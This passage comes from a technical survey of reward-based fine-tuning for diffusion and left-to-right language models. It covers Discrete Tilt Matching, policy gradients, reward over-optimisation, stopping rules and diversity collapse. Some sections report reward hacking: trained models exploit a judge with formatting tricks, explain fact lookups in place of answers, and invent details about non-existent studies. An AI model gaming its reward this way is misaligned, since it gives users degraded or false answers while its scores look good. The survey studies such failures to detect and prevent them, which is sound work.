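| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 32.4 | 16.8 | 27.7 | 77.2 |
| d1 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 32.5 | 80.6 |
| wd1 | 37.4 | 52.3 | 32.1 | 81.5 |
| UniGRPO | 37.4 | 43.0 | 67.0 | 82.5 |
| SPG | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 | 86.1 |
| DTM | 36.0 | 81.3 | 99.2 | 81.6 |

DTM was clearly best on the two puzzle tasks. The Countdown test has 256 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, so its lead of more than 10 points is unlikely to be noise. On Sudoku, DTM also reached a higher reward than SPG in less time on the same hardware. On mathematics, DTM trailed SPG by four to five points. Allowing 512 tokens raised DTM's MATH500 score to 40.2%, still below SPG's 41.8%.

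According to the theory in *Discrete Tilt Matching*, sufficiently accurate token predictions determine the whole distribution. The weaker results therefore suggest that the predictions were still inaccurate or that the model had moved less far along the tilting path. The paper instead suggests that better single-token predictions may not produce coherent long arguments.

The Sudoku result is the most impressive but also the furthest from the theory. The puzzles were only four by four, and the prompts included three solved examples. Training used one answer per puzzle and no random sampling, so the weights couldn't favour one answer over another to the same puzzle. They could only make the model imitate its answers more strongly on the puzzles where it had done well. The model evidently generalised from these puzzles to the others, but this is closer to learning from its own best answers than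 to tilting a distribution.

LLaDA generates text in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, filling in each block in a flexible order. Hiding tokens at random across the whole answer therefore trains the model on many half-finished texts that never occur during generation. In an ablation, hiding tokens in the same block pattern as generation gave 81% accuracy on Countdown, compared with 67% for random hiding.

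DTM also preserved the model's rare ability to solve Countdown questions that require multiplication or division, while SPG lost it. The starting model solved 1.95% of these questions, compared with 2.78% after DTM and none after SPG. The test is small, so these percentages may represent only a handful of questions.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of gradual tilting. DTM differs from SPG in its loss, its reuse of samples and its treatment of probabilities. The tests of step size are more relevant, and they show a large benefit from small steps in the maze but not in Countdown.

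### Policy gradients for diffusion language models

An ordinary policy gradient needs the gradient of log π(y). Zekri and Boullé (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, recover it from the discrete score. Because all the probabilities sum to one,

∇ log π(y) = −Σ π(y′) ∇ log(π(y′)/π(y))

where the gradient is with respect to the network's weights and the sum covers every other text y′. Their method, Score Entropy Policy Optimization (SEPO), combines this identity with PPO-style clipping. The network provides ratios only for texts that differ in one token, so the practical update leaves out most of the terms in the sum.

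Zekri and Boullé tested SEPO on SEDD Medium, a diffusion model with 320 million parameters, using a reward model trained on human preferences. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared answers to 153 prompts and chose the fine-tuned model's over the original's 64% to 71% of the time when training used 128 generation steps, and 73% to 76% of the time with 1,024. The answers were still poor. When asked for help with a piano piece, for example, the better model continued the instructions instead of following them. Zekri and Boullé had skipped supervised fine-tuning, and they didn't compare SEPO with another training method on this task.

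In *A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* (July 2026), Zhang, Sheng and colleagues avoid the sum over orders by recording the order in which the model filled in each answer. The relative probability of that sequence of steps under the new and old models is a product of token-probability ratios. Calculating it exactly requires a network pass for every step, so they estimate it from a random sample of the steps. Eight steps worked about as well as 16 or 32.

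The objective is the reward minus a KL penalty on the whole generation process, measured from the pretrained model. If only the final answer is rewarded, the optimal distribution over answers is the usual π∗. The method can also reward partial answers, in which case the optimum tilts each sequence of steps by its total reward. The reward, β and the reference model stay fixed, so this is a one-shot method.

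With answers of 128 tokens, the method solved 88.2% of Sudoku puzzles, while the best of three rival methods solved 29.9%. Its results on GSM8K, MATH500 and Countdown were within about one point of the best rival. The Sudoku gap probably comes mainly from the reward. Zhang and colleagues penalised half-finished answers that contained anything other than the digits 1 to 4, while the rival methods could get a quarter of the maximum reward by guessing digits at random. Giving the rivals a similar penalty on their final answers would make the test fairer.

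These scores aren't comparable with DTM's. The Sudoku prompts contained no solved examples, and all methods trained for only 1,000 steps. SPG, which appears in both papers, scored 70.7% on Countdown with 256 tokens in the DTM paper but 57.0% here. That gap is larger than DTM's lead over SPG.

### What these methods have in common

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many fine-tuning methods for continuous diffusion models minimise versions of the same loss. At each generation step, the loss pulls the model's score towards

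reference score + estimated guidance

and may also pull it towards the score of the previous model. The guidance points towards unfinished samples that are likely to lead to high rewards. The pull towards the previous model limits the size of each update, but the final target still depends on the fixed reference.

The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the guidance. Some predict the finished image and use the reward's gradient at that prediction. This estimate varies little, but it can be badly wrong early in generation, when the image is mostly noise. Others finish the image and use only its reward, which gives an estimate that is correct on average but varies widely. Lee and colleagues found that a slightly biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one when samples are limited. By using more samples on the early steps, they reached a score of 0.97 on GenEval, a test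 of whether images match their prompts, about five times as fast as an earlier method. They took the earlier method's results from its published graph instead of rerunning it.

Their proof doesn't cover text, and reward-weighted likelihood training, the closest relative of DTM, falls just outside it even for images. But the exact tilt has a similar form. For any visible text x, define

G(x) = log E_a[exp(h r) | x]

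The probability of filling a position with v at the next tilt level is then

q_{a+h}(v) = q_a(v) exp(G(x with v) − G(x))

The difference in G acts as the guidance. DTM learns the effect of this guidance from weighted answers, without calculating G. Policy gradients use sampled rewards to estimate which tokens to favour, and rewards for half-finished answers can provide some of that information earlier. Flaws in the reward affect all of these methods, and Lee and colleagues say that their improvements don't eliminate reward hacking, in which a model exploits those flaws.

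### What carries over to left-to-right models

The covariance relation holds for a left-to-right model if the visible text is everything written so far. The cycle of sampling, weighting, refitting and repeating also works for such a model, as refreshed BOLT shows. The noise reduction works too, because the frozen model's next-token probabilities can replace part of the target in the same way. Storing or recalculating those probabilities would take some extra memory or compute.

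DTM's advantage over policy gradients may not carry over to left-to-right models. The policy gradient methods it was compared with had to approximate the probability of an answer, but a left-to-right model calculates it directly. This makes GRPO a stronger baseline for left-to-right models, as the BOLT experiments suggest, where it trailed only slightly. DTM also reuses each answer with different tokens hidden. This has no direct equivalent in a left-to-right model, which already learns from every token of an answer in a single pass.

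The 14-point gain from matching the block pattern applies only to models that can fill in text in different orders. SEPO also depends on a network that produces ratios between neighbouring texts. A left-to-right model could calculate the same ratios, but after changing an early token it would have to rescore everything that follows, which would be slow for long answers.

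## Testing for reward over-optimisation and deciding when to stop

With a flawed reward, both diffusion models and left-to-right models are subject to reward over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising after the quality it stands for has levelled off or begun to fall. Small training steps alone don't correct an error in the reward, although gradual training is sometimes presented as a protection against over-optimisation.

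### The proxy-and-gold experiment

Collecting human ratings throughout a training run is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. Gao and his co-authors then optimised a GPT-3 language model against a proxy and used the gold model to score the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and many later papers reused this design.

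Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score roughly followed these two curves:

best-of-N sampling: d(c₁ − c₂d)

reinforcement learning: d(c₁ − c₂ log d)

The constants c₁ and c₂ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Whatever the constants, the shape of each curve determines how much of the peak gain a developer keeps by stopping too early or too late.

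| KL, relative to its value at the peak | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

By these curves, stopping at half the ideal KL gives a better result than overshooting to double. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit another.

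Gao and colleagues also compared several strengths of KL penalty. Penalised runs reached a higher proxy score at the same KL, but their gold score was no higher. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the start, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, as expected in the ideal case. However, they warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

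### What later tests found

Direct preference methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL grew, and with weaker penalties it often peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the training data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little sign of it with IPO.

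A more recent test found a plateau instead of a collapse. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies from both families, with three runs per combination. They measured the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward didn't support:

1 − (gain in gold reward / gain in proxy reward)

In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Across the four combinations, it ended between 41% and 66%, yet the gold reward fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, but the evidence is weak because it comes mainly from single runs at other penalty strengths.

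The plateau also hid a large drop in accuracy on simple factual questions, because the ordinary test prompts contained few of them. The proxy built on Llama gave higher scores to answers that displayed diligence, and the language models trained against it learned to explain how to look up a fact instead of stating it. The Qwen model's accuracy on these questions fell from 41% to 21%, and the Llama model's from 35% to 2%.

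More preference data delays over-optimisation, but the delay grows slowly as data is added. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the useful KL grows with the logarithm of that number, so ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

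Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern with best-of-N and with exponential tilting, which they applied by reweighting 8,192 stored answers per prompt. (*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, under simplified assumptions, the two methods' distributions converge per token for long answers.) The tilting test involved no training, so the limit seen there comes from the proxy and not from the optimiser. The theory assumes that all the comparisons are chosen in advance, so it doesn't rule out a larger benefit from labelling new answers as the model changes.

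### Whether small steps are safer

In the earlier version of the three-response example where C's high reward is a mistake, true quality is the probability of B. It rises from 25% to 39% at tilt level 1 but falls to 8% by level 4, whether training takes four exact steps or one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL penalty limits how far the model follows a flawed reward but doesn't correct the reward. The same is true of a small step.

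The gradual run produces a model at level 1 that the developer can test before going further. This helps only if the developer tests it and is willing to stop. One-shot training allows similar tests, because the developer can save checkpoints during the run or use DeRa to approximate weaker tilts afterwards. The more distinctive advantage of gradual training is that the developer can correct the reward between rounds, before the model has moved far in the wrong direction.

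Wang and colleagues tested a form of continuous correction by checking a random sample of training answers against the gold reward. A checked answer received its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a penalty if the proxy reward had been much too high. They made the penalty larger when checks were rarer, so that the expected penalty stayed constant. Checking 20% of answers raised the win rate over the starting model from 66.6% to 71.4%, while checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large gave 67.2%. With more frequent checks, more answers are also trained on their gold reward, so the size of the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

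Resetting the reference model sometimes seems to help when real training departs from the ideal path. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, described earlier, resets gave a higher gold score at a given KL from the starting model than any fixed penalty they tried. The table shows win rates against reference summaries.

| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
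| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The advantage didn't carry over to general instructions. On the AlpacaFarm dataset, resets were about as good as an ordinary KL penalty for two Qwen models and worse for a third (49.2% against 52.8%). Resetting the reference in DPO changed the summarisation win rate by less than two points in either direction.

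Ackermann and colleagues suggest that long training between resets leads the model to "flat" solutions, where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. They argue that reward models tend to be more accurate at such solutions. In their runs, the reward model's error fell along with the size of the gradient during each round. But their proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, not text. Resets also require many more gradient steps. The summarisation results are a good reason to try resets, but they don't show that gradual training is safer in general.

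### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

A limit on the KL divergence can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some models achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in quality.

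For example, suppose that errors are independent of quality and that the probability of an error above x is 1/x³, for every x above 1. A model could produce answers with errors above some cutoff more often and otherwise keep the relative probabilities of answers the same. The table gives four such models, all with exactly the same true quality as the starting model.

| Cutoff | Share above it at the start | New share | Rise in average proxy reward | KL from the start |
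|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 2.1 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 2.5% | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 |

The proxy reward rises as the KL falls. Making an answer more common adds KL in proportion to its new share times the logarithm of how many times more common it has become. That logarithm grows far more slowly than the size of the errors. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same variance, a KL of 0.0005 could raise the average by only about 0.03.

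Smaller steps don't solve this problem. With these errors, the average of exp(a × reward) is infinite for every positive a, so even the smallest exact tilt is undefined. Real answers have a maximum length, which keeps the average finite, but a round with a small KL could still include a large exploit.

Thin-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of quality. Tilting by the sum of quality and error then tilts each separately, so quality rises however large the typical error is. Real errors are probably not independent of quality. The over-optimisation Gao and colleagues saw suggests that the answers a proxy overrates most are often bad in other ways.

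Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Starling's rewards for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Its rewards for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify but were consistent with thin tails. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35, and it would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

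This evidence makes the catastrophic case seem unlikely for these two reward models, but can't rule it out. A set of 16,000 samples reveals little about answers with a probability of one in a billion, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Capping the reward removes the infinite case, but the reward then no longer reflects any real differences in quality above the cap.

### How ten small resets add up

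When the reference is updated each round, the KL within each round can stay small while the model drifts far from where it started. Suppose each of ten rounds ends at a KL of 1 from its own reference, and rewards follow a bell curve under the starting model. If distance is measured as the square root of KL, each round moves the model by 1. The rounds all move it in the same direction, so the total distance is 10 and the KL from the starting model is 10² = 100.

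Gao and colleagues assume the same kind of addition when they apply their curves to repeated rounds, because it roughly matched how KL grew in their runs. If rounds move in unrelated directions, the total is closer to 10. The starting probabilities can also limit the total, which can never exceed 3.0 in the three-response example.

Because of the hidden drift, the recorded KL may not show when to stop. Suppose the gold score peaks at a KL of 25 on the reinforcement-learning curve. The run above reaches that peak in its fifth round. By the tenth, its KL is 100 and the run has lost 39% of the peak gain, although the recorded KL was 1 in every round.

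Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with new labels and a newly trained reward model in each, adds c₂d log k to the final gold score. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain of one. That seems far too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the full gain is still available each time a new reward model is trained. In simulations by Wolf and colleagues, most of the improvement had come by the third round.

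### A fair comparison with one-shot training

A gradual method that collects new labels often gets more labels in total than the one-shot run it is compared with, so the one-shot run should have the same number of labels and the same starting reward data. A second useful baseline is to train the original model in one run against the final reward model from the gradual method. If this does equally well, the benefit came from the better reward rather than from training gradually.

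A fair comparison gives the gradual and one-shot methods the same total compute, including sampling, gradient steps and calls to the reward model, and the same tuning effort. Tuning matters because the best penalty strength varies between models, and a poorly chosen one makes a baseline easy to beat. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried six strengths for some of its baselines, and the values it used for four models ranged from 0.005 to 0.1. If the gradual method uses resets, the one-shot baselines should include one with penalty strength β/T, which has the same ideal endpoint as T rounds at strength β.

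The main plot should show the judge's score against KL from the starting model, using the same KL estimator for every run. Because methods use KL so differently, each method's best checkpoint is also worth comparing. The final scores must come from prompts that weren't used to choose those checkpoints. Otherwise, if 20 equally good checkpoints each have a standard error of 3 points, and the errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will on average look almost 6 points better than it is.

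Several seeds are necessary, preferably with a new reward model for each, because a single reward model may happen to have a flaw that hurts one method more. Three seeds are a reasonable minimum but give only a rough idea of the variation. Each method also needs about 1,600 prompts, before counting differences between seeds, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two win rates near 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

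The final judge should not be the model that labelled the training data. Wang and colleagues used two Gemma models that had not done any of the labelling as judges, and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. Their verdicts matched the gold reward on about 86% of pairs. Even unrelated judges may share a bias towards long or confident answers, so people still need to rate a sample.

### Stopping signals and how they mislead

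The proxy reward usually keeps rising during over-optimisation, so it can't show when to stop. If it levels off, the model may have reached peak quality, gone past it, or stopped learning. The training measures in DPO are no better. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, win rate had almost no relation to either the loss or the accuracy in predicting the stored preferences.

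A limit on KL divergence from the starting model is easy to apply, but its value has to be set using earlier runs with a similar reward model and training method. Rare, severe exploits can still occur when the divergence is low, and harmless changes in wording may raise it.

An independent judge's score on held-out prompts is the most direct signal of over-optimisation, although it is noisy and can miss failures that those prompts don't test. A sensible rule is to stop after several checks without improvement, then keep the earliest checkpoint whose score is within one standard error of the best. The curves above suggest that stopping a little early does little harm. Known weaknesses are also worth testing separately. Wang and colleagues asked models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Models trained against the Qwen-based proxy invented details in 97% to 100%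 of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training.

The relation between the proxy reward r and true quality q can give an earlier warning. Along the tilting path, average quality changes at the rate

d/da E[q] = Cov(q, r)

where the covariance is over the current model's answers. Quality therefore stops rising when the covariance reaches zero. In the example where C is overrated, the covariance is 0.16 at the start, 0.07 at level 1 and −0.13 at level 2. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) studies a closely related problem: using several human ratings of each answer to predict, before training, how much a small amount of optimisation will help.

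A developer can estimate the covariance by sampling several answers to each prompt and having a judge score them. The estimate can be too favourable if the sample misses the answers that the proxy overrates most. In the example, a sample of eight answers from the starting model contains no C about 66% of the time. An average over all prompts can also stay positive while some kinds of prompt are getting worse, so it helps to calculate a separate average for each kind.

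The size of the gradient is a warning sign that takes less work to measure. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with another language model as judge, the gradient grew as the model began to exploit the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags. But the gradient also jumps after every reset, and it can stay small if the model settles on a stable exploit, so a small gradient doesn't show that the answers are good.

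Answer length is easy to monitor but can be misleading. In one set of runs by Wang and colleagues, answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens, yet differences in length accounted for only about 30% of the unsupported reward. In another test, a length penalty brought answers down to 152 tokens but lowered the win rate from 66.6% to 60.4%. A sudden change in length is a good reason to read a sample of answers before starting the next round.

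## Checking diversity and retained abilities

A model can pass the tests for over-optimisation and still have lost something useful. A judge's average score doesn't fall when the model starts giving the same good answer every time, or when it gets worse at tasks the test prompts don't cover.

Good answers can disappear because the target is so narrow that even perfect training would favour only a few of them. They can also disappear because the optimiser drifts away from a broader target, or because they become so rare partway through training that later batches no longer contain them, as in the coverage collapse described earlier. These problems need different fixes, and a small example helps to tell them apart.

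### Two equally good answers

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, each with a reward of 1, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. As explained earlier, tilting preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers, so π∗ still favours the more likely answer by 9 to 1 for any β. The same holds after any number of exact gradual steps, whether or not the reference moves.

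GX-Chen and colleagues find that the target itself is narrow in two common situations. One is when rewards are equal, and the other is when the penalty is weak and rewards differ slightly, as in the earlier example with β = 0.001. They conclude that the correct solution to the problem the developer set often involves losing diversity, whatever algorithm is used.

Between these cases, the more probable answer depends on β. In one of their simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75, and a better one had a reward of 1 but was 6.7 times rarer. The target gives the two equal probability at β ≈ 0.13. A gradual run reaches this balance at a tilt level of about 7.6. A developer who wants both answers could stop there, but the balance point differs between prompts.

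*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula for π∗ to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse. This doesn't conflict with the result from GX-Chen and colleagues, because in that proof any probability above zero counts as avoiding collapse, while GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward answer to be likely.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every answer above a quality threshold to

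r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

where z is the good answer in the batch that the reference model finds most likely. In the example, the rare answer gains about 2.2β and the target becomes 50:50. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on open-ended chat with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. RLOO, in the table, is a version of REINFORCE that compares each answer with the others in its group.

| Training | Reward from a second model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
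|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA gave more kinds of answer without lowering the reward, but it didn't recover the lost variety of meaning. One reason for caution is that its target spreads probability evenly over texts rather than ideas, so a solution with a thousand acceptable wordings would get a hundred times as much probability as one with ten.

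An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability, also flattens the ratio. If the bonus is as strong as the KL penalty, the target ratio falls from 9 to 3 in the first round. With the bonus, moving the reference does matter, because the ratio keeps falling, to 1.7 in the second round and 1.3 in the third. The starting model's influence fades, including its preference for fluent text, so combining the bonus with a moving reference is risky unless the reward penalises nonsense.

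### Which fault is it?

The developer can also use the formula for π∗ to find out why a trained model's answers lack diversity. The developer takes prompts with at least two known kinds of good answer and compares their ratio in the trained model with their ratio under π∗. If the two match, the lack of diversity comes from the target, and the developer has to change the reward or β. If the trained model is much narrower than π∗, the problem arose in training. In the 9:1 example, 44 samples without the rare answer are strong evidence of a training problem, because a model that matched π∗ would produce this result only about 1% of the time.

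After a gradual run, this comparison has to use the starting model's probabilities. If the rare answer vanished in round two, it is already missing from the reference for round three, so the ratio against that reference will look correct.

The ratio between answers can drift because the update rule is faulty or because the batches lack the rare answer. To find out which, the developer can return to a checkpoint from just before the answer became rare and resume training with that answer in every batch, weighted so that the average update stays the same. If the ratio now holds, the original batches were missing the answer. If it keeps drifting, the update rule is the cause.

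The update rule alone can greatly reduce diversity among correct answers. Suppose the starting model gives two correct answers probabilities of 45% and 5%, and a single wrong answer 50%. Exact tilting keeps the ratio between the correct answers at 9 to 1, but ordinary gradient ascent on the logits, with exact gradients and no KL penalty, raises it to about 80 to 1 by the time accuracy reaches 99%.

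Something similar probably happened in the simplest language-model experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number. Across several penalty strengths and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The target would have kept the starting model's ratio, so it can't explain why runs collapsed to one number, especially when that number was 2. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. An even target may help partly because it keeps the probability of both answers far from zero.

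TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had already attributed mode collapse to the optimiser. They changed how training calculates the advantage, so that a fixed reward moves the model only a fixed amount from its starting point. Outside simple cases, the model didn't collapse, but it was unclear what training would converge to.

### Matching a chosen distribution

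Instead of maximising a reward and accepting whatever target results, a developer can choose the target first. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, studied an early method of this kind, distributional policy gradients. The developer gives every text y a non-negative score P(y), which defines the target p(y) = P(y)/Z. Training then minimises the forward KL divergence KL(p‖π), with updates proportional to the average of

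(P(y)/π(y)) ∇log π(y)

over samples from the current model. This looks like a policy gradient with P/π as the reward, but it doesn't maximise the average of P/π, which is Z for every model that can produce all the texts.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes KL-regularised RLHF, which it calls KL control, as a special case of distribution matching where the target is P = π_ref exp(r/β) and the reverse KL replaces the forward one. The general method can also express goals that no reward for single answers can, such as mentioning a woman in half of all biographies.

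Korbak and Dymetman's team fine-tuned small GPT-2 models on ten such tasks. Models trained with plain REINFORCE quickly learned to include a required word or topic, but their texts became repetitive. KL control reduced the repetition but didn't prevent it, while distribution matching kept the texts varied. For a single required word, the matching target is the starting model's distribution over texts that contain the word. With a yes-or-no reward, the target of KL control approaches that same distribution as β goes to zero. If these runs used that reward, KL control's extra loss of variety came from training, not from the target.

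The paper's own contribution was to subtract Z from P/π, which reduces the noise. With this change and 256 samples per batch, the model learned to use the word "amazing" in half its texts after about a million samples. Without the subtraction, it never reached half. Distribution matching still depends on how often the desired texts are sampled. The starting model used the word once in 10,000 texts, so only about one batch in 39 contained it at first.

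Sinha and colleagues propose a remedy for collapse, inverse probability scaling, that has nearly the same form. It divides an outcome's reward by its probability, which amounts to choosing P = r, so each outcome's target probability is proportional to its reward. They argue that a KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only pulls the model towards the reference. However, this target may give poor answers too much probability. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the best one gets only 9% of the probability.

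### Trajectory balance and FlowRL

Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, use the squared loss

(log Z + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β)²

with log Z estimated from a group of answers to the same prompt. The loss is zero for every answer only when π = π∗, so the target is the same as in KL-regularised RLHF. On samples from the current model, the average gradient also points the same way. The advantage is that the answers can come from anywhere, including older versions of the model. Several machines can generate answers continuously while another trains on them.

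Gradual fine-tuning raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 40.3% to 54.6% in 82 minutes on four GPUs, nearly 50 times as fast as the only other method with similar accuracy. On Reddit summaries, a small Pythia model trained this way won 86% of comparisons, the same as PPO.

The researchers measured diversity only on a third task, in which a model learns to write prompts that provoke harmful replies. With GPT-2, the prompts were less diverse than those from an older, slower system with the same loss (the average distance between prompts was 0.42 to 0.49, compared with 0.65). With a Llama model, they were more diverse than the older system's (0.35 to 0.37, compared with 0.32), but fewer of them provoked harmful replies.

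The first two experiments lowered β during training, so they were technically gradual, but the intermediate targets had little effect. On mathematics, the tilt level rose from about 71 to 250. With correct-or-wrong rewards, almost every answer is already correct at 71. On summaries, the tilt level rose slowly from 1 to 1.3 and then jumped to 20.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted the same loss to long chains of reasoning:

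w (log Z + (1/L) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β r̂(y))²

Here L is the length of the answer, w corrects for samples from a slightly older model, and r̂ is the reward after subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In this formula β multiplies the reward, so a larger β tilts the model more strongly toward high-reward answers. Zhu and colleagues set β to 15. A small extra network learns log Z.

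They present FlowRL as matching the full reward distribution instead of chasing its peak. But dividing by L changes the target. The loss is zero when

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = L (β r̂(y) − log Z)

so a 1,000-token answer gets a tilt 1,000 times as heavy as the settings suggest. Two equally rewarded answers of the same length still keep their reference ratio. The reference and β stay fixed, so the method is essentially one-shot, although the normalised rewards shift as the model improves.

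The figures below show the percentage correct. Each mathematics row is an average over six benchmarks, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. Pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct.

| Test | Start | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 23.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 35.6 |
| Mathematics, 32B model | 22.7 | 38.3 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
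| LiveCodeBench, average answer | 30.7 | 32.8 | 35.1 | 37.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@16 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 56.3 |

FlowRL has the best accuracy in every row, but the evidence that diversity explains this is weaker. Greater variety should help most when the model has many attempts, yet FlowRL's lead over PPO is smaller at pass@16 (1.8 points) than for the average answer (2.3). However, GPT-4o-mini rated FlowRL's solutions to competition problems as nearly twice as diverse as PPO's. Removing the correction w lowered the 7B score from 35.6 to 26.7, below GRPO's, so implementation details matter at least as much as the choice of target.

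### Matching the data instead of a reward

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, introduced Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), which uses example answers and no reward model. A frozen copy of the starting model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its features φ. For each prompt, training minimises

‖E_model[φ(y)] − E_data[φ(y)]‖²

usually together with the ordinary supervised loss. If the features are rich enough, only the distribution of the example answers makes this zero.

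The gradient works like a reward that rises when an answer resembles the example and falls when it resembles the model's other answers. Suppose the model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the examples are split evenly between the two, and the features record only which answer was given. The common answer then gets an average reward of 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8, and the rare one gets +0.8. Both rewards reach zero when the model gives each answer half the time.

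Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on coding and translation, sampling only eight tokens at a time. On HumanEval, EBFT did better than supervised fine-tuning and at least matched reinforcement learning with tests as the reward, for both single answers and pass@16. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that EBFT improved performance in programming languages other than Python, while supervised fine-tuning made it worse.

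The theory behind EBFT includes a version with a KL penalty, whose optimum is a reweighted version of the reference model, but the experiments left the penalty out. As tested, EBFT trains the model in a single stage to match the data. It suits tasks that have good examples but no reliable reward, though its objective does not encourage outputs better than the examples.

If every method reached its target exactly, the two answers in the 9:1 example would end up as follows.

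| Method | Common to rare | Target during training |
|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised RLHF | 9 to 1 | Fixed |
| MARA | 1 to 1 | Fixed |
| Inverse probability scaling | 1 to 1 | Fixed |
| Distributional policy gradients | Developer's choice | Fixed |
| Trajectory balance with asynchrony | 9 to 1 | Moves as β falls |
| FlowRL | 9 to 1 at equal length | Nearly fixed |
| EBFT | As in the examples | Fixed |

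### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

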